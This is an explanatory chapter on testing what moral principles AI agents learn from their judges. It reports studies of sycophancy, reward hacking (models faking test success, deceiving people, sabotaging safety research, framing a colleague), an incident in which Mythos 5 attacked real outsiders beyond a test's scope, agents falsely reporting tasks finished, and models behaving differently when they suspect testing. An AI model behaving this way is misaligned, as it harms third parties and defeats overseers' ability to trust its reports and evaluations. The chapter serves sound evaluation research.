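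One useful test for sycophancy is to give a model both sides of the same conflict. For example, a teenager asks whether it was wrong to get angry at a mother who went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether it was wrong to go. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four chatbots 1,000 pairs like this and counted how often a model told both parties they were not in the wrong. DeepSeek did so in 43 percent of pairs through the public chat page and in 82.3 percent through the interface for software developers. On other measures, such as softening deserved criticism, the public versions were generally more sycophantic. A designer who tests only the developer version may therefore get results that don't apply to the version the public uses.

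Clearing both parties is not always flattery. The models had only two verdicts to choose from, so clearing both was the only way to indicate that neither person was at fault. But the test does not rely on Reddit to decide who was right, so it depends less on the commenters' biases than the 51 percent figure does.

People who compare answers often prefer the flattering one, so their judgments may be what makes models sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this by testing three small open models after each stage of their training. The table gives the models' scores for social sycophancy, as a percentage of the answers scored.

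| Model | After pre-training | After imitating example answers | After training on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Sycophancy rose most when the models learned to imitate example answers, before they were trained on anyone's preferences. Across three tests of sycophancy, training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Commercial models may differ, and the example answers might have come from models that had already learned to please people. But a developer who corrects only the judge's feedback would probably leave most of the sycophancy.

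Agents can also exploit the quirks of an AI judge. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained with it learned to mention goblins, and the habit grew when OpenAI used some of their answers to train new models. This was harmless, but a moral judge that overvalued apologies would similarly produce an agent that apologises often without changing its behaviour.

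In the goblin case, the models may only have picked up a habit that scored well. Højmark and colleagues studied a more deliberate behavior they call *reward-seeking*, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. When they asked one model for a random odd number but left a stray note in its input indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers, the model answered 4.

To measure reward-seeking, they proceed as follows:

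1. They train one copy of a model on invented documents according to which the grader rewards some feature, such as a style of programming, while the developer wants the opposite.
2. They train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and subtract the second copy's rate of using the feature from the first copy's.

If the first copy uses the feature in 90 percent of tasks and the second in 20 percent, the *grader gap* is 70 points. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap. In an OpenAI training run without safety training, the gap tended to grow over time. The researchers then tested honesty with a task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected its honesty much more late in training than early on.

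An agent that has learned to please its judge could pass every moral test it recognised as a test. Designers can look for this problem by changing what the agent believes about the judge, or by comparing its usual judge's scores with those of a judge it has never trained on. If only the usual judge's scores keep rising, the agent is learning what that judge rewards.

Rogero warns that penalising a model during training when its reasoning shows a plan to please the grader can teach it to hide such plans and cheat anyway. It is safer to use the model's reasoning to find flaws in the judge and then fix them.

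### When cheating spreads

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a coding model might make a program exit before the tests run, so that no test can fail. *Countdown-Code* (2026) argues that an imperfect reward and enough training can produce this behavior in an otherwise well-behaved model, and finds that it carries over to new kinds of task. An agent that learns to cheat on its scores might also start to behave badly in other ways, which would be more worrying.

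In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid tested whether models that learn reward hacking also misbehave in other ways. They taught models about reward hacks, through invented documents or hints in the instructions, and trained them by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that were open to those hacks. In six tests of wider misconduct, models that had learned to hack also deceived people, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. Further training on human feedback made them behave well in casual chats but not in more complex tasks.

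The most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that hacking the tests is acceptable. The model still hacks, but the misconduct doesn't spread to other behavior. The model gets the same kind of rewards for the same kind of hacks with or without this permission, so the harm seems to come from learning to do something it treats as forbidden. Prohibiting hacks is a poor alternative. Rogero cites a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR in which a model hacked 80 percent of the time both with the original instructions and when asked not to cheat, and 95 percent of the time when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended.

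Later experiments have given mixed results on how serious the spread is. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. When the instructions described the hacks, the models learned them in most settings, but the wider misconduct was uneven. In the runs they report in detail, the rate of misconduct averaged between 2 and 15 percent across the tests. Much of that came from a single test, in which the model works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. One model framed the colleague 71 percent of the time, and another never did.

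Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3. They trained it on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, which it could usually pass only by cheating. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combined several kinds of misconduct, the models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculation prompting lowered the scores to about the level of models that never cheated.

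In contrast, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained two open models that hacked often and inventively in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*. One of them replaced a basic system program with a fake that always reported success. Yet both models scored close to zero on nearly all of Anthropic's six tests. Yudelson and Ivanov even told a model during training that hacking was "terrible and evil", hoping it would come to see itself as wicked, but this had no such effect.

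Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks rather than a new character. They never gave the models documents about reward hacking. Such documents may have led the models in other studies to link hacking with malice. A commenter on their post mentions unpublished attempts that failed to produce wider misconduct, so the published successes may make the effect look more common than it is.

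The largest follow-up suggests that the answer depends on whether the model can earn a score. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that were open to hacking. In simulations, the model attacked other organisations' computer systems to steal the answers to a test, and tried to get around safety monitoring. Before this training, it never made such unauthorised attacks. But the trained model appeared well aligned where there was no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving. Tests that ask a model about its values would have missed the problem. This may explain some of the disagreement between the studies, but not all, because Yudelson and Ivanov also looked for misconduct in tasks where the model could act.

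The standard remedies may also hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a model on recipes, 20 percent of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave harmful answers 8.7 percent of the time when someone mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when they were bored on a road trip. After inoculation prompting, instructions that resembled the inoculation prompt could also set off the misconduct, even if they had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the model learned from its own outputs or from examples with reasoning, which is closer to how large developers train.

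These experiments suggest looking for misconduct in situations that resemble the ones where the agent learned to fool the moral judge. They mostly used coding tasks, so we don't yet know whether an agent that learns to fool a moral judge would go on to lie about other things. Since the remedies are imperfect, it makes sense to fix a judge's known weaknesses before training rather than rely on repairing the agent afterwards.

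### A critic that falls behind

At first, a delivery robot ignores everyone in the water and needs the correction "rescue people who are drowning." A month later, it goes to every rescue but always heads for the nearest swimmer, even when another has been in the water much longer. If the judge still says "rescue people who are drowning," the robot learns nothing new and may start to change behavior that was fine.

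Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, studied this problem with a *critic*, a language model that comments on another model's attempts so that it can try again. They found that an agent's typical mistakes changed during training. They therefore trained the critic alongside the agent and rewarded it for the improvement that followed its comments:

critic's reward = ln((1 − score before + 0.1) / (1 − score after + 0.1)).

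With a top score of 1, the critic earns 0.05 for an improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 and 0.29 for an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95. This gives the critic an incentive to find the small faults that remain once the agent is good.

The table gives the results for an agent with four billion parameters.

| Task | No critic | Critic that never changes | Critic trained alongside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
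| Online shopping | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Household tasks | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Science experiments | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Web research | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

An outdated critic was worse than no critic on household tasks and science experiments. With a larger agent, it was worse only on the science experiments, where the score fell from 81.2 to 72.2.

None of these tasks was about morals, and the method is harder to apply to moral learning. An outside program scored every attempt, so the researchers could tell whether a comment had helped. Often no such program is available to score answers to moral questions. If the judge's own verdicts supply the scores, a critic could raise those scores by teaching the agent to please the judge. Li and colleagues note that a biased reward would mislead both models.

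A designer can still measure how often a correction changes what the agent does next. If corrections change its behavior less often while outside judges keep finding faults, the critic is probably no longer addressing the agent's current mistakes. The designer should then give the critic new examples of those mistakes, with verdicts from people. The critic should not adapt its standards to the agent, because a critic that accepted whatever the agent does would stop correcting it.

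### What explicit rules make visible

If an agent's rules are readable, people can catch some of these errors before they do any harm. They can see that "if someone in an orange jacket is in the water, rescue them" is a bad rule. They can notice that a robot that pauses at the bridge to save its battery has no rule about people, even if it has never hurt anyone. They can also object to a prejudice the agent learned from the judge, because it is written out as a sentence.

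But the rules don't stop the robot from learning a wrong principle. It will add a biased judge's rule as readily as a sound one, and one correction can still lead it to rank a rule above others in too many situations. If the robot has no label for a relevant fact, the omission is hard to spot, because a reader has to think of something that isn't on the list. When developers infer principles from comparisons that seldom involve serious harm, the principles will have similar gaps.

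An agent can also learn a rule that looks right but misapply it. The rule "If someone is drowning, rescue them" fails if the detector for "drowning" has learned to look for orange jackets. A robot that learns its rules only from corrections gets no reward for pleasing its judge, so it is less likely to learn rules that flatter the judge. But the networks that carry out the rules may still be trained with rewards, and may learn to get them without doing what the rules require.

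Written principles offer less protection when a language model has to apply them. Jose and Stastny tried to prevent the spread of misconduct by training Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model accepted the idea and defended it in debates. But after it learned to hack, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. A developer who relied on the model's stated beliefs would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

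## Testing what the agent has learned

Developers can ask four separate questions about an agent that learned its moral principles from a judge. An agent that does well on one may still do badly on the next, as the example of an AI therapist that should report patients in danger shows.

| Question | Test | How the therapist can pass and still fail the next question |
|---|---|---|
| Does it predict the judge's verdicts on new cases? | Compare its verdicts with the judge's, including on kinds of case it never trained on | It says "report" whenever a patient names a place, because every patient in danger so far has named one |
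| Does it give the reasons the judge would give? | Compare its reasons with the judge's, then change the facts it cites | It says that danger calls for a report, but in a live conversation it stays silent |
| Does it act on them? | Put it in the situation and record what it does | It reports exactly when its judge would, and so overrides psychiatric patients' refusals as its judge does |
| Was the judge right? | Ask people who had no part in the training | – |

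### New kinds of case

Developers usually set aside some judged cases at random, train the agent on the rest and see how well it predicts the withheld verdicts. This test is often too easy. If a developer has 1,000 judged conversations and sets aside 200, nearly all of the 200 will resemble something in the other 800. An agent that copied the verdict from the most similar conversation would do well without having learned any principle.

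The test is harder to pass if the developer leaves a whole kind of case out of training. For example, the therapist could train on everything except conversations about domestic violence, then be tested only on those. The developer can repeat this for each kind of case. A therapist that has learned to look for danger should cope, but one that has learned the typical wording of a suicide threat will not. Some failures will be excusable, because a new kind of case can raise a consideration that the therapist couldn't have learned from its training. Developers can use even those failures to see where a person should still decide.

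Developers also need a baseline and a ceiling to interpret the score. If 90 percent of acts are permissible, a program that approves everything agrees with the judge 90 percent of the time, so developers should separately count the wrong acts that an agent approves. If the judge departs from their usual verdict in 15 percent of hard cases, an agent that always predicts the usual verdict will match only 85 percent of the judge's new answers to those cases.

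### Pairs that differ in one fact

The therapist in the table learned from patients who were in danger and named a place, and from patients who did neither. Two principles fit those cases, and they disagree about the other two combinations:

| Case | In training? | "Report danger" | "Report when a patient names a place" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In danger, names a place | Yes | Report | Report |
| Not in danger, names no place | Yes | Stay silent | Stay silent |
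| Not in danger, names a place | No | Stay silent | Report |
| In danger, names no place | No | Report | Stay silent |

One pair of messages can expose the mistake. In both, the patient is going to the park, but in one they plan to hurt themselves and in the other they plan to feed the ducks. If the therapist calls for help both times, its decision didn't depend on the danger.

Developers need pairs of cases that differ in one fact, including some where that fact should change the verdict and some where it should not. The first kind is needed because an AI therapist that reports every client would pass every pair of the second kind. Counting a pair as correct only if both verdicts are right also helps, because an agent that picks verdicts by coin toss would then average 25 percent instead of 50.

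Dargasz ran a similar test on the bridge by changing only the swimmer's chance of drowning. The robot went to help every time, but it saved far fewer people when the risk was much higher. Somebody who saw only the number of people saved might think the robot had become less willing to help. Developers should therefore record both the agent's choice and the outcome. They also have to decide beforehand how large a change in the risk should alter the verdict.

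### What 300 clean cases prove

Suppose an agent commits no violations in 300 test cases. If its true rate of violations is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

This equals 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent, so at 95 percent confidence the developers can rule out only violation rates above about 1 percent. An agent that meets 10,000 such cases a month could still commit about 100 violations a month. For any large number of clean cases *n*, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean cases.

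The real limit is often worse:

- If the 300 cases are 30 rewordings of ten situations, and the agent treats all the rewordings alike, the developers really have only ten cases. The limit is then 26 percent.
- If whoever checks the results notices only 80 percent of violations, the limit rises from 1 percent to about 1.2 percent.
- If the 300 cases cover ten kinds of situation equally, each kind has only 30 cases, and the limit for any one kind is about 10 percent.

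The calculation doesn't cover kinds of cases that the developers left out. If they make up 2 percent of the cases the agent meets in use, and it gets them all wrong, its overall violation rate could be nearly 3 percent despite the clean record.

### Scoring the reasons

Older moral benchmarks mostly score verdicts, but some recent ones score the reasoning. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, such as which considerations an answer should mention and how it should weigh them. To check that the criteria didn't favour one verdict, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of arguments scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55.

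The reasoning of 14 models satisfied 81.1 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9 percent of those about weighing considerations logically. For example, in a dilemma about chess students who train with an AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't connect relying on the AI with playing worse in the coming tournament. Models' scores in mathematics and programming did not predict their scores on these criteria.

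Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the marks that models lost. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had models write the criteria, as the experts had done. Three leading models had earned 68 to 72 percent of the marks for their answers, but their criteria covered 84 to 89 percent of what the experts' criteria contained. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 percent of the experts' sets of criteria broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those sets raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

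This is good evidence that the models know more than their answers showed, but weaker evidence that they can weigh what they know. Llama 3.2, with three billion parameters, wrote criteria that covered 81 percent of the experts' content, although its answers scored 54 percent. If such a small model nearly matches the best ones, the task probably measures how many considerations a model can list. Zhu and Lazar themselves distinguish listing considerations from organising them into a sound answer.

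Another approach is to make the model defend its verdicts. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) tests models on 200 ambiguous dilemmas. The model can reach any verdict, but it must then answer critical questions suited to the type of argument it used. A model that argues from consequences, for example, might have to explain how likely those consequences are. The score depends on how well the model defends its verdict against these questions.

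Developers should also compare the agent's reasons with its judge's across many cases. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned when explaining their verdicts on Reddit dilemmas. The ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions but only 35.2 percent of the people's. An agent could give an acceptable reason in every case without ever mentioning most of what its judge cares about.

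### Whether the stated reason affects the choice

An agent may repeat the judge's reason without using it to decide. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) checked whether 13 models' choices in six classic dilemmas matched their justifications. They sorted the models' answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. About 86 percent of the answers fell in the top two stages, compared with about 20 percent of people's.

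Most models gave reasons that matched their choices. A few, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave higher-stage reasons for choices that the researchers linked to lower stages. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and two people at the same stage can make opposite choices, so such a mismatch doesn't prove much.

A better test is to change the facts of the case and run it again. If the therapist says it called for help because of the danger, the developer removes the danger. If the therapist still calls, either the danger played no part or something else was enough by itself. The developer should then remove facts that the therapist never mentioned. If the therapist doesn't call when the patient no longer names a place, the developer has found the reason that the therapist left out.

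*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applies the same idea inside the model. In a simple grid world with no moral content, the researchers edit the model's written reasoning or internal activity and check whether its next action changes.

### Judging an act and doing it

Asking an agent what it would do isn't enough to test what it has learned. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks models separately whether reporting somebody is right, whether people would do it, and whether the model itself would. The answers can reveal a difference between a model's principles and its intentions, but they don't show what the model would actually do.

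*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares a model's moral judgements with its actions. The model first judges an act as an observer, then is placed in the same situation as the one who must act, and the researchers record what it does. Each scenario also has a version without the pressure to misbehave. If a model acted against its own judgement in 30 of 100 scenarios with pressure and in 10 of the 100 without it, the pressure would account for about 20 of the contradictions. The other 10 could come from inconsistency in the model's judgement or from the switch from observer to agent.

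In July 2026, during the UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond what the test allowed in nine of 43 runs.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst of these runs in a simulation. They stopped the model just before an attack and edited its summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information showing that the target was a real outsider. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the target.

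After about four edits, the model usually said that an attack would do harm and was outside its task. But even with all 16 edits, it went on with the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Of the seven models compared, six often carried out an attack that they called harmful when asked about it. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was a real person, they found a clear gap in three models.

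The edits also tested the reason Mythos 5 often gave for attacking, which was that its target was just part of the exercise. If that belief had caused the attacks, strong evidence against it should have made them rarer. The researchers add that the model's bad arguments always favoured carrying on, which they take as a sign of motivated reasoning. They had no access to the details of its training, so they can't say with confidence what caused this.

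All these results come from cybersecurity exercises, and a robot or a therapist might behave differently. Still, an agent's good answers are poor evidence that it will behave well during a long, difficult task.

Agents with readable rules can have a similar gap. Dargasz's robot had learned all of its judge's rules and still walked onto the bridge behind people, which the judge had meant to forbid. Dargasz also describes a worse case, in which a robot rewarded for each rescue would probably learn to push people into the water so that it could pull them out. The robot could do this with perfect rules and an excellent number of rescues, so a test would have to record how people got into the water.

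For the same reason, developers shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of what it did. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a two-week trial in which 20 AI researchers worked with autonomous agents. In several cases, the agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer system showed they had not.

### When the agent suspects a test

An agent may behave well only because it thinks somebody is testing it. In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models into 100 simulated scenarios with a similar temptation. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider in 60 percent of runs. Of two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none.

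The researchers can't tell how much of this large improvement came from better values and how much from better guesses about the test. Mythos 5 considered that the task might be a test of its alignment in only 2 percent of runs, while Anthropic's more recent models did so much more often.

A model can also look worse than it is if it suspects that the scenario is fake. GPT-6 Astra attempted the final stage in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent it said that its tool results were made up. It might be more careful if it thought that real people could get hurt.

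An agent can have a clean record because the wrong act was hard to carry out, even if it hasn't learned that the act is wrong. GPT-5.5 never reached the final stage, but when it held back, it mainly cited practical obstacles. It might have acted differently with an easier target, so developers should include test cases in which the wrong act is easy.

Developers can make an agent less likely to suspect a test by building test cases from records of real use. They can also run each case with and without signs that it is a test, and report how often the agent mentions being tested. Because an agent may suspect a test without saying so, developers also need to check a sample of its behavior in ordinary use.

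### Checking the judge

The tests so far can show only that the agent follows its judge. If the agent agrees with the judge in 95 percent of cases and the judge is right in 90 percent, the agent is right 85 to 95 percent of the time. The figure depends on whether the agent disagrees with the judge when the judge is right or when the judge is wrong, and more testing against the same judge can't settle that.

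People who did not train the agent should review its principles. In GenEth's test, only the outside ethicists disagreed with the program. Reviewers should give their own verdict on a case before they see the agent's, because they may otherwise accept any answer that sounds reasonable.

Dargasz suggests an Ethical Turing Test, in which people assess whether an agent's decisions are ethically adequate. They would also see the agent's reasoning, so they could object to a bad principle even if it had led to a good decision. Developers can check the reviewers by slipping in ten principles they know to be faulty. If the reviewers catch seven, they are probably missing about three in ten faults of that sort.

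Results can also give the judge a reason to reconsider. Dargasz argues that a robot that acts on reasons shouldn't be evaluated by the number of people it rescues, because a robot with good priorities will still save fewer people when the water is more dangerous. But a judge who learns that the robot arrives too late in most cases may decide that the robot should have waited for the bridge to clear. Changing the verdict this way is sensible only if the figures match what happens in real rivers.

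### Testing after every update

An agent that keeps learning can lose something it had right. Programmers have the same problem with software, and they deal with it by re-running old tests after each change, which they call regression testing. Developers can do this with moral principles:

1. Log every correction with the full case, the verdict, the reason, the judge and the version of the agent.
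2. After each update, run all the old cases again, together with pairs made from them.
3. For every verdict that has changed, look for a stated ground. The judge may have named a fact that distinguishes the cases, or may have overruled the old verdict.
4. If there is no such ground, undo the update and show the judge both cases.

This would catch the contradictory corrections on the bridge. After the second judge said the robot should have waited, the robot would fail the old case in which it had learned to rescue, because it would now be free to ignore both people. The developers would restore the old ranking and ask the judge what was different. Without the third step, the old cases would prevent the developers from correcting the judge's early mistakes.

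At the canal, the robot learned to rank keeping the footpath clear above helping a drowning swimmer. Testing it only on old cases would not have caught this mistake, because it had never met a case in which it could not do both. A program could have created one by adding a fence to the recorded case. Whenever an update ranks one rule above another, the developers should therefore generate a case in which the two rules conflict and ask the judge about it.

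To undo an update to a neural network agent, developers restore a saved copy of its weights. Some verdicts will change by chance, perhaps 37 in 500 old cases if the agent is as inconsistent as the models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested. Developers can run the old version twice to measure how often its verdicts change by chance, then check whether clearly more change after the update. They should also keep some old cases out of all further training, because an agent can pass a case it was trained on without having learned the principle. Replacing the model that applies a constitution is also an update.

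The agent should refer unfamiliar cases to a person. A case may be unfamiliar if it is serious and none of the agent's rules applies, if the rules conflict and have no ranking, or if several copies of the agent trained on different cases disagree about it. The therapist can hand a conversation to a clinician on duty. The robot at the bridge has no time to ask, so its judge has to decide in advance what the robot should do when it is unsure.

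Referral creates work for people, since an agent that refers 5 percent of 10,000 monthly cases leaves them 500 to decide. It also misses unfamiliar cases that look familiar to the agent. For example, a robot with no label for life jackets will treat a swimmer wearing one like any other swimmer. People should therefore also review a random sample of the cases in which the agent was confident.
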